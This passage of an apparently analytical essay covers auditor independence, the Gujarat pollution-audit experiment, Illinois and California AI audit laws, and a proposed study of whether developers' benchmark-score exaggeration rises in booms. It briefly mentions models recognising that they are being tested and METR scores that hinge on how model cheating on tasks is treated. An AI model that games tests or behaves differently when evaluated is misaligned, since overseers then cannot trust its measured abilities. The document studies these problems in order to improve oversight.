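Δ*ₚ* = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of the repeat readings.

They averaged this separately over the water pollutants and the air pollutants, then averaged the two results. A score of zero means the auditor matched the repeat readings, and a negative score means the auditor reported too little pollution. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at 45,000.

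### Effects on reports and on pollution

The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit, for all pollutants together, as implied by the researchers' estimates.

| Rules | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. But auditors still reported 39% of plants as just under the limit for particles in boiler smoke, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

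Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms. A stricter comparison, which also uses the repeat measurements, gives a difference in the same direction, but it is not statistically significant.

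About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at 408 plants. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The researchers think the extreme readings were genuine, because other samples from the same plants were also far above average.

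The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. They had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Honest reports would probably have had less effect if the regulator had been unable or unwilling to act on them.

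### What the experiment cannot separate

The researchers introduced the lottery, the central fund and the repeat checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that each would be weak alone. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still be valuable despite the checks. A lottery would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of an audit, and without checks an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the numbers.

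Pay for accuracy began a year later, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. However, the bonus was not randomized, and that year the researchers also reassigned auditors and showed them how the accuracy formula applied to their earlier reports. Some auditors may have responded to learning that someone was comparing the numbers.

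There is also tentative evidence that the checks mattered. Late in the second year, the researchers began to check plants under the old rules too, without warning the auditors. Audit firms with a recently checked client then reported more accurately at plants under the old rules.

Higher income does not seem to explain the results, because audit firms that worked under both sets of rules had the extra money under both. Honest work was not especially profitable either, since starting to take real measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while the average fee rose by only 21,000.

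Certification and limits on repeat audits applied to both groups, so the experiment did not test them. But the old system was largely corrupt despite having both, so they are not enough by themselves. The experiment also provides no evidence on booms and downturns, since it compared plants in the same market over two years.

### Repeat checks for AI audits

A pollution auditor and a college can measure the same chimney with the same instruments, but two careful teams testing an AI model may disagree because they used different harnesses. They may also agree and both be wrong, for example because the model recognised both tests. A bonus for agreement could then encourage auditors to run the most predictable tests.

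AI audits are also much rarer. If each of an auditor's 15 clients has a 20% chance of a repeat check, the chance that at least one is checked is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or 96%. With three clients, it is only 49%. A useful AI version would therefore repeat a random part of every audit, without telling the auditor in advance which part.

Another approach is to plant a known fault. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which the person in charge randomly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. In an AI audit, an oversight body could ask the developer to disable one monitor in a test environment without telling the auditor. An auditor who missed the change would have made a clear mistake, whichever harness they used. This would test whether auditors look carefully, but not whether they can find dangers that nobody has thought of.

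### What Illinois and California require

The Illinois law is closer to the old Gujarat system than to the experiment because developers hire their own auditors. From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that comparable laws in California and New York do not require such audits.

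The Act forbids a developer from making the auditor's fee depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer can still hire a different auditor next year. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year and expects to keep the client for five years. A harsh first report doesn't affect this year's fee, but it puts $8 million of later fees at risk. The Act also doesn't stop a developer from asking several firms for a preliminary view and hiring the most lenient, as bond issuers could with rating agencies.

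The Act does not define "financial interests", so the scope of its ban on them is unclear. The ban would presumably cover shares in the developer but might not cover a joint product like the one Accenture sells with Anthropic.

The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, which includes following its own safety framework. A developer that raises a danger threshold can therefore still receive a clean report, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

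The developer must also publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving the report. The report must explain the auditor's methods, name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The developer makes the redactions, to protect trade secrets or security, for example, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. The state agency and the attorney general also have a right only to the redacted version, though another clause anticipates that they may obtain an unredacted one.

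California's AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, regulates auditors instead. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out "covered" AI audits. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can investigate auditors and remove them from the registry. The summary mentions no duty for developers to undergo an audit.

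California's bill became weaker on job moves between auditors and their clients. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The summary of the final law lists neither rule. The law does prohibit auditors from seeking or negotiating a job with the client while they are working on the audit, and from conducting an audit if any relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An auditor could still apply for a job with the client the day after finishing the audit, unless the state decides that hoping for a job counts as such a relationship.

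| Question | Old Gujarat rules | Gujarat experiment | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | A lottery | The developer | No rule in the summary |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | The developer | No rule in the summary |
| Who approves auditors? | The regulator | The regulator | Nobody, but they must show competence | The state registers them |
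| Who can dismiss them? | The plant | Not the plant | No rule, so presumably the developer | The state can remove them from the registry |
| What is public? | Reports go to the regulator | Reports go to the regulator | A summary and redacted report | Details of registered auditors |
| When does it start? | 1996 | 2009 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

The White House Accord is weaker than either law because a developer could presumably change its assessor or leave the accord without legal consequences. Illinois will accept a federal regime in place of its own rules only if that regime requires equivalent independent audits, so a voluntary accord is unlikely to qualify.

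### Which bias each proposal would block

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. They treated the selection, payment and rotation of auditors as separate parts of auditor independence, and warned that AI policy had concentrated on audits that companies run or commission themselves. In one case they cited, a consulting firm audited the hiring-software company HireVue, but HireVue controlled how the results were made public.

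*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard contract terms that would prevent developers from shopping for favourable auditors. It also recommends an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the non-profit body created by a 2002 law to oversee the auditors of US public companies. That body decides who may audit, investigates misconduct and sets fines. Its AI counterpart could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems. Those organisations could gain business from such a regime, though they would also be subject to the new overseer.

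The same US law restricts the other services that auditors may sell to their clients. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also supported compulsory rotation of auditors, but the law did not include it.

| Design | Bias it blocks | Bias it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by lottery or an outside body | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Auditors may want a job at the developer |
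| Payment from a central fund | Fear of losing the developer's fees | Auditors depend on whoever runs the fund |
| Repeat checks | Careless or invented results | Both teams may make the same mistake |
| Rotation | Loyalty to a long-standing client | The developer may choose another lenient auditor |
| Cooling-off period between jobs | Softening a report to get a job | Friendships and jobs after the period ends |
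| Ban on selling other services | Protecting a second source of income | Hope of later business |
| Publication of every audit | Hiding the less favourable report | Every audit may be too short |

The first two designs work best together. A developer that pays an auditor it did not choose can still delay payment or argue about the audit's scope. An auditor paid from a central fund still has a reason to please the developer if the developer decides whether to choose it again. Neither design gives an auditor more time or better access, so the law would have to guarantee those separately.

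### Audit budgets in booms and downturns

The Gujarat fund came from money raised for a study. A permanent fund for AI audits would need a regular income, but a levy on developers' revenue would raise less in a downturn. The following figures are invented.

Suppose developers earn $200 billion a year during a three-year boom and $100 billion a year during the three-year downturn that follows. A 0.1% levy raises $200 million a year in the boom and $100 million a year in the downturn. An auditor costs $500,000 a year in the boom, when developers compete for the same staff, and $400,000 in the downturn. The fund could spend the levy as it arrives or save part of it in a reserve.

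| Use of the levy | Spending per boom year | Auditors in the boom | Spending per downturn year | Auditors in the downturn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend it at once | $200 million | 400 | $100 million | 250 |
| Save to keep spending equal | $150 million | 300 | $150 million | 375 |
| Save to keep staff equal | $167 million | 333 | $133 million | 333 |

If the fund spends the same amount in the boom and the downturn, it gets fewer auditors in the boom. If developers exaggerate most in booms, the fund needs more auditors then, and spending the levy at once would be better. The reserve is more useful if developers exaggerate most when they are short of cash. Nobody yet knows which is true for AI, so keeping the number of auditors steady is a reasonable compromise.

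The number of auditors per model also depends on how many models developers release. If they release 40 a year in the boom and 20 in the downturn, spending each year's levy in that year provides 10 auditors per model in the boom and 12.5 in the downturn. If they keep releasing 40, the downturn figure falls to about six. If the fund instead builds a reserve to keep staffing constant, it saves $100 million over three boom years and spends it all over the three downturn years, so in a fourth downturn year it could afford only 250 auditors.

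The fund could instead charge developers for its actual costs. Illinois will raise the money to administer its law this way, but that money does not pay for the audits. Each large developer pays a share of the estimated cost and of any earlier deficit. In the example, 333 auditors would cost developers 0.083% of their revenue in the boom and 0.133% in the downturn. The fund would not need a reserve to keep the auditors employed, but the charge would take a larger share of revenue when developers could least afford it. If one developer failed, the others would have to pay more.

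Legislators can also hold back money already in a fund. California will put auditors' registration fees in a special fund, but the agency can spend them only when the legislature approves. In a recession, politicians might prefer to limit spending. A law that released a minimum amount automatically would reduce this risk.

A fixed audit fee causes a different problem in a boom, when the cost of an honest audit can rise above it. The Gujarat fee of 45,000 rupees was 12.5% above the cost of auditing a textile plant. If wages and laboratory charges had risen by more than that, honest auditors would have lost money and had a reason to skip measurements again. An AI fund would need to adjust its fees as testing costs and researchers' pay changed.

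### Scarce experts, trade secrets, capture and routine

A lottery could assign a team of biologists to a cybersecurity audit, and only two or three teams in the world may be qualified for a particular job. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, suggest appointing auditors from a pool according to their expertise. A fund could then draw lots among the qualified teams. Even if there were only two, the developer could not pick the friendlier one. Better terms may also attract auditors. In Gujarat, more firms offered to take part than the experiment needed, but those firms already existed, whereas AI auditors would take years to train.

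Developers may object that an auditor they did not choose could leak trade secrets or also work for a rival. The Illinois Act already lets developers restrict auditors' notes and copies and require them to read documents on site. The same rules could apply to an assigned auditor. A developer could also be allowed to reject one team for a stated conflict of interest, but not to keep rejecting teams until it got the auditor it wanted.

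If a public body chooses the auditor, its choice could be biased too. In a boom, a government that wants its AI companies to win might choose lenient auditors, much as Britain's research council steered Lighthill towards a harsh review. A lottery limits this because officials cannot pick the auditor, but they could still decide who enters the draw and what the auditor examines. Publishing both decisions before the draw would make interference easier to notice.

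Public bodies can also make mistakes without any pressure. Raji and colleagues recall that until 2019 the US standards institute's regular tests of facial recognition did not measure differences between demographic groups. Some people later turned out to be up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Public auditors therefore need outside critics and enough staff. Stein and colleagues estimate from nine case studies of other high-risk industries that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff to audit AI. They call the estimate rough and did not measure how well the nine systems worked.

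Audits can also become a formality. Gujarat's auditors filled in a standard form every year, and hardly anyone at the regulator relied on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit conclusions expire when a system changes too much, and that auditors state how thoroughly they checked the developer's claims. It proposes four levels of assurance but describes the top two as not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the developer.

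These labels would help readers, but a developer also needs a reason to fix what an auditor finds. A polluting plant in Gujarat could have its electricity cut off, while the fine for a first violation in Illinois is at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer subject to the audit rule.

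## How to tell whether bias moves with the market

Researchers in Gujarat exposed false pollution reports by measuring the same plants a second time. An independent test of an AI model can likewise reveal the reporting gap, which is the difference between the reported score and the independent one. Nobody appears to have published a series of these gaps covering both a boom and a downturn. Researchers could build one, but two careful teams testing the same model often get scores that differ by more than any plausible effect of the market. One boom and one downturn are also a very small sample, however many models are tested in each.

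### Why rising scores prove nothing

Suppose a developer's best model scores 60% on a test, and a year later, with the market booming, its next model scores 75%. The published scores would be the same whether the new model was 15 points better or only 5 points better with 10 points of added exaggeration. Scores would also rise in a downturn if developers kept improving their models, so comparing average scores in good and bad years mostly measures progress.

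The reporting gap removes the progress. Let *q* be the model's true score, *a* the developer's bias, *b* the independent evaluator's bias and *h* the effect of any difference in how the two ran the test. Apart from random error, the developer reports *q* + *a* + *h* and the evaluator reports *q* + *b*. Subtracting one from the other gives

reporting gap = *a* − *b* + *h* + random error.

The true score cancels out of the gap, but changes in the gap show changes in the developer's bias only if *b* and *h* stay the same when the market turns.

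### The credit-rating tests applied to AI

Dilly and Mählmann tested for a boom bias by comparing credit ratings with bond spreads, later downgrades and the ratings of an agency that investors pay. The adaptation to AI proposed below is new, and nobody seems to have tried it.

A bond spread is an outside judgement of risk made at the same time as the rating. AI models have no equivalent, so the closest substitute is an independent score from soon after release. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) notes that independent checks arrive weeks to months after a model's release. A study would therefore need a fixed window, such as 60 days after release, to avoid comparing quick checks in one period with slow ones in another.

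To check for later downgrades, researchers could test the same model again after a year, with new questions or a corrected answer key. If booms inflate scores, models released in a boom should lose more points than models released in a downturn. This test suits AI better than bonds, because a recession can damage a company that once deserved its rating but doesn't make an unchanged model worse. However, developers withdraw old models, so only those with downloadable weights are sure to remain available. On a dangerous-capability evaluation, the sign of flattery is a later upward revision, because a lower score makes the model look safer.

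For AI, the equivalent of the comparison with an investor-paid agency is to compare two outside evaluators of the same model, one that depends on developers and one that has no stake in the result. This doesn't require the developer's own score, so it also works for tests where the developer published no results.

### The gaps already on record

Epoch AI's comparison of scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, is the nearest thing to a series of reporting gaps. It covers eight models released between 2023 and 2025, each from a different developer. It leaves out Mistral, which had not reported its own score.

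| Model | Self-reported score | Epoch's score | Reporting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 0.4 |

Epoch found no statistically significant gap for any model and concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. Taken together, the gaps are slightly less reassuring, because six of the seven are positive and they average 1.1 points. Epoch judged each gap against an error of 2 to 3 points, which probably includes chance variation from the choice of questions. That variation should largely cancel out because both parties used the same questions, and the gaps do vary much less, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Given that spread, an average of 1.1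 points would arise by chance about once in 40 times. A slightly better prompt could explain the average gap as easily as exaggeration could.

Epoch AI included only the best model it had tested from each developer, so the comparison misses some larger gaps. Anthropic claimed 65% on the same test for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch measured 55% (±3 points) over 16 runs and attributed the gap to differences in settings. On FrontierMath, the gaps for three OpenAI models ranged from −2 to 21 points. All these models came out during the investment boom, so the figures give some idea of how much gaps vary but don't show what happens in a downturn.

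### How much the set-up matters

GPQA Diamond is one of the easier tests to run because each question has four possible answers, but Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes four widely used software packages that give the model different instructions. When Epoch varied the prompt and the randomness of the answers for one of OpenAI's open models, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so that range could be due to chance.

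Harnesses matter much more when a model has to use tools. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness shifted scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. The interface through which testers reach the model can matter too. The developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and a common one on tau-bench, a test in which a model deals with a simulated customer.

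Several companies may host the same open model, and Epoch found that the model's scores depended on which company hosted it. Some cut answers short or refused requests when they were busy. Epoch normally avoids counting these errors as wrong answers but did so in this experiment, so a careful evaluator would see smaller differences. The faults were worse for newer models, so an evaluator that tests a model in its first week may score it too low, which makes the developer look more dishonest. If evaluators hurry more in a boom, technical faults alone could produce a boom bias.

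The results of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 are a more extreme example. The benchmark consists of simple games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

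| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Both scores are legitimate. The Standard harness compares developers' models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built. OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels.

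According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports still compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW admits it made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, so its lead is 55 points rather than 92. A researcher who entered 99.9% as a developer's score and 62.7% as an independent one would record a gap of 37 points, even though ARC Prize published both figures on the same page.

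The scoring rule can matter as much as the harness. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours) differ only in how METR treated cheating. Even the lowest, which follows METR's usual rule, has a 95% range of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR also thinks the wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

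Estimates for long tasks are uncertain even when nobody disputes whether the model cheated. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. A study of market bias should probably leave out time horizons until METR has harder tasks.

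### A register of releases

A study could start by listing every model that a chosen group of developers releases. Researchers would add each release to the list before looking for its scores, so that a missing score would show up as a blank. For each score, they would record the exact model version, the harness, the number of attempts, how cheating was handled, who ran the test, and who paid for it.

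Part of the infrastructure already exists. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) introduces a common format for results and a public database that volunteers help to fill. The database covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, and it can store a model's answers to individual questions, so researchers could check whether two evaluators disagree about a few questions or about the whole test. But volunteers do not add results at random, so researchers have to draw up the list of releases before they turn to the database.

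The test settings also need to match. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that an outside auditor run each test with both the developer's harness and a standard one, and publish both results when the model comes out. Researchers could then see how much of the gap between the developer's reported score and the auditor's standard score comes from the harness. Suppose a developer reports 73%, and the auditor gets 70% with the developer's harness and 62% with the standard one. The harness accounts for 8 points of the 11-point gap, and 3 remain unexplained. The 3 points are the better measure of exaggeration, but the 8 are also worth recording, because a developer might build a more elaborate harness in a boom than its customers will ever use.

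Researchers should choose a market measure in advance, such as the amount investors put into AI developers during the six months before each release. The measure should cover the months before the release because test results can move the market. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says that poor results on an American speech benchmark in 1987 helped cause a long decline in AI funding. If researchers measured investment after each release, they could mistake the effect of a bad score for its cause.

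Finally, the study has to group evaluations by how much the evaluator depends on the developer.

| Dependence | Example | What the developer could withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| None | An evaluator downloads an open model and pays its own costs | Nothing |
| Access | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Early access, free use and approval of the report |
| Money | Accenture's work at Anthropic | Fees and other business |

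The label applies to each evaluation rather than to the organisation that ran it. Epoch AI, for example, accepted money from xAI to test Grok 4 but has tested many other models without payment from their developers.

A public register might also change developers' behaviour. In a study of more than 4,000 corporate bond issues, Dilly found that ratings were more accurate when investors also traded credit default swaps on the borrower. These contracts pay out if the borrower defaults, and their prices give a running estimate of that risk. If a register opened in a downturn and had a similar effect on developers, gaps would shrink for a reason unrelated to the market. To avoid this, researchers could reconstruct the earlier gaps first and wait until the study ended to publish new ones.

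### The regression

Each observation is the gap *G* between a developer's score and one outside evaluator's score for the same model on the same test. The regression is

*G* = β₀ + β₁*M* + β₂*D* + β₃(*M* × *D*) + β₄*A* + β₅*H* + *u* + *e*.

*M* is 1 in a boom and 0 in a downturn. *D* is 1 if the evaluator depends on the developer for access or money and 0 otherwise. The last column of the table uses the earlier invented example, in which the developer exaggerates by 10 points in the boom and 3 in the downturn, and a dependent evaluator overstates the boom score by 7 points.

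| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Usual gap in a downturn, measured by an evaluator with no stake | 3 |
| β₁ | Extra gap in a boom, measured by an evaluator with no stake | 7 |
| β₂ | Difference that dependence makes in a downturn | 0 |
| β₃ | Further difference that dependence makes in a boom | −7 |

A positive β₁ would support the boom hypothesis, and a negative one would fit the rival prediction that developers exaggerate more in downturns. A negative value of the interaction term, β₃, means that dependent evaluators move closer to developers' own figures in a boom. Without this term, the example's two boom gaps of 10 and 3 would average 6.5, hiding half of the increase since the downturn.

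*A* is the age of the benchmark, which controls for answers leaking into training data over time. *H* marks any remaining difference in harness, *u* is a developer's usual tendency to report high or low, and *e* is everything else. Adding a term for each developer's cash reserves would test whether firms short of money exaggerate more. Dangerous-capability evaluations need a separate regression because the signs reverse.

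β₃ also has an innocent explanation. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its coding harness for the test of GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators with this kind of help may get higher scores because they elicit more from the model, and an evaluator without it would then be the one in error. If developers helped evaluators more in booms, β₃ would be negative even though nobody had yielded to pressure. Running the same harness in both groups would remove much of this problem.

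### How many models a study needs

Suppose the average gap is 3 points larger in a boom than in a downturn, and individual gaps vary around their average with a standard deviation, σ, of 5 points. The number of models needed in each state of the market is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / *d*²,

where *d* is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With σ = 5 and *d* = 3, the answer is 43.6, so the study needs 44 models in each state, or 88 in all.

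| Standard deviation of gaps | Difference to detect | Models in each state |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3 points | 16 |
| 5 points | 3 points | 44 |
| 10 points | 3 points | 175 |
| 5 points | 1 point | 393 |

Matching the settings is therefore worth a lot of effort. If it halves the spread from 10 points to 5, the study needs a quarter as many models. The GPQA gaps vary by only about 1 point, but judging by the FrontierMath gaps, a spread of 5 may be optimistic for difficult tests.

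Estimating β₃ can take more data. If each model is tested by only one kind of evaluator, dependent or independent, the study needs 88 models in each of four groups, or 352 in total, to detect a difference of 3 points. If both kinds test every model, the developer's score cancels out, and 44 models in each state are again enough, provided the difference between the two evaluators' scores has a standard deviation of 5.

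Models from the same developer also tend to have similar gaps, because the same people choose the prompts and write the announcements. Suppose the 44 models come from four developers with 11 each, and the correlation between gaps at the same developer is 0.2. The sample then provides as much information as 44 / (1 + 10 × 0.2), or about 15, unrelated models. Comparing each developer's gaps in booms with its own gaps in downturns helps if its habits persist through the cycle.

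### Why one cycle is little more than one observation

The calculation treats each release as independent, but models released in the same boom have much in common besides the market. Developers may all have switched to tasks that need complicated harnesses, or an accident may have made everyone more careful. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, came a few months before share prices fell. Any such change shifts many gaps at once, and adding more models from the same months does not average out its effect.

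Suppose each boom and each downturn shifts all its gaps by a random amount with a standard deviation, τ, of 2 points, for reasons unrelated to money. The standard error of the difference between one boom and one downturn is then

√(2τ² + 2σ²/*n*) = √(8 + 1.1) ≈ 3.0 points.

That is as large as the difference the study is designed to detect, so the study's power falls from 80% to about 17%. Even with unlimited models, the standard error would be 2.8 points. Recovering 80% power would take about eight booms and eight downturns, even if researchers knew τ in advance. They could not estimate τ from a single cycle, because a real effect of the market and a random shift would look identical.

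Dilly and Mählmann had the same problem and reduced it by using an investor-paid agency as a comparison. β₃ has a similar advantage because an event that affects all evaluators equally cancels out. Individual developers may also run short of money at different times, which would provide several small downturns within one boom. A consistent pattern in both comparisons would be much better evidence than 44 extra models from the same year, though neither would establish a general law about cycles.

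### Missing results and tests that wear out

*The novelty exposed* (2026) examines 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights, which are the easiest for outsiders to test. Only eight of the reports include any third-party evaluation, though evaluators may have published some results elsewhere. In another 22, some or all of the comparison scores were copied from other reports. If the register treated a copied score as independent, it would record a gap of zero for a number that nobody had checked.

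Missing results can create the appearance of a cycle where there is none, or exaggerate a small one. Suppose there are 60 releases in a boom and 60 in a downturn. Researchers can measure the gap for 44 of the boom releases, with an average of 6 points, and for 58 of the downturn releases, with an average of 3. If the missing gaps were all zero, the true averages would be 4.4 and 2.9, and the difference would fall from 3 points to 1.5. Reporting how much the missing results could change the difference would be more honest than assuming that the missing models resemble the rest.

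Few tests last long enough to cover a whole boom and downturn. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* says that most now saturate within months and that very good ones last a year or two. The gap between reported and true scores also shrinks near the top of the scale. An exaggeration that raises a score from 60% to 70% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.56. The same multiplication raises a true score of 95% by only 1.7 points, to 96.7%. If a boom ended just as models mastered a test, the gap would shrink as though developers had become more honest. Researchers could compare odds instead of percentages and leave out tests on which most models score above 90%.

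They also need to link old tests to new ones by running some of the same models on both. Composite indexes are a poor substitute, because their contents change. For example, Artificial Analysis had reached version 5 of its index by late October 2026, as the title of *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026) indicates.

Predicting a missing score from another benchmark is too imprecise to reliably reveal exaggeration. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* fits a line through 34 models' scores on SWE-bench Verified (coding) and GPQA Diamond (science). For a model that scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified, the line predicts about 87% on GPQA Diamond, but the 95% range extends 16 points either way, so an exaggeration of 10 points would easily fit inside it.

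### What rankings can and cannot reveal

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, would object to relying so heavily on percentages. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he argues that benchmarks have reliably shown which models are better, but not how good they are. When researchers trained the leading image-recognition models on a deliberately different set of pictures, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed the same. Hardt therefore considers rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks.

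His point is a good reason not to treat 5 points on one test as equal to 5 points on another. The reporting gap avoids part of the problem by comparing two scores on the same test. A study could also check whether developers rank their own models higher than outsiders do. Rankings are more reliable than percentages, but they can't detect an exaggeration that the whole industry shares, because if every developer exaggerated by 7 points in a boom, all the rankings would stay the same.

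Hardt also thinks that rankings have become less reliable for language models. Nobody outside the developer knows how closely the training data resembled the test, so a worse model may score higher because it was better prepared. He suggests giving every model the same preparation before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tries a version of this that needs no separate training data. The models' rankings on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, initially differed but agreed much better after the preparation.

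Giving a model's rivals the same preparation for a test could help to separate tuning for the test from other kinds of bias. If the model's lead then disappears, familiarity with the test probably explains it. However, outsiders can prepare a model only if they can train it. For most of the leading commercial models, they would need the developer's permission, and a developer that had tuned its model to the test would have little reason to agree.
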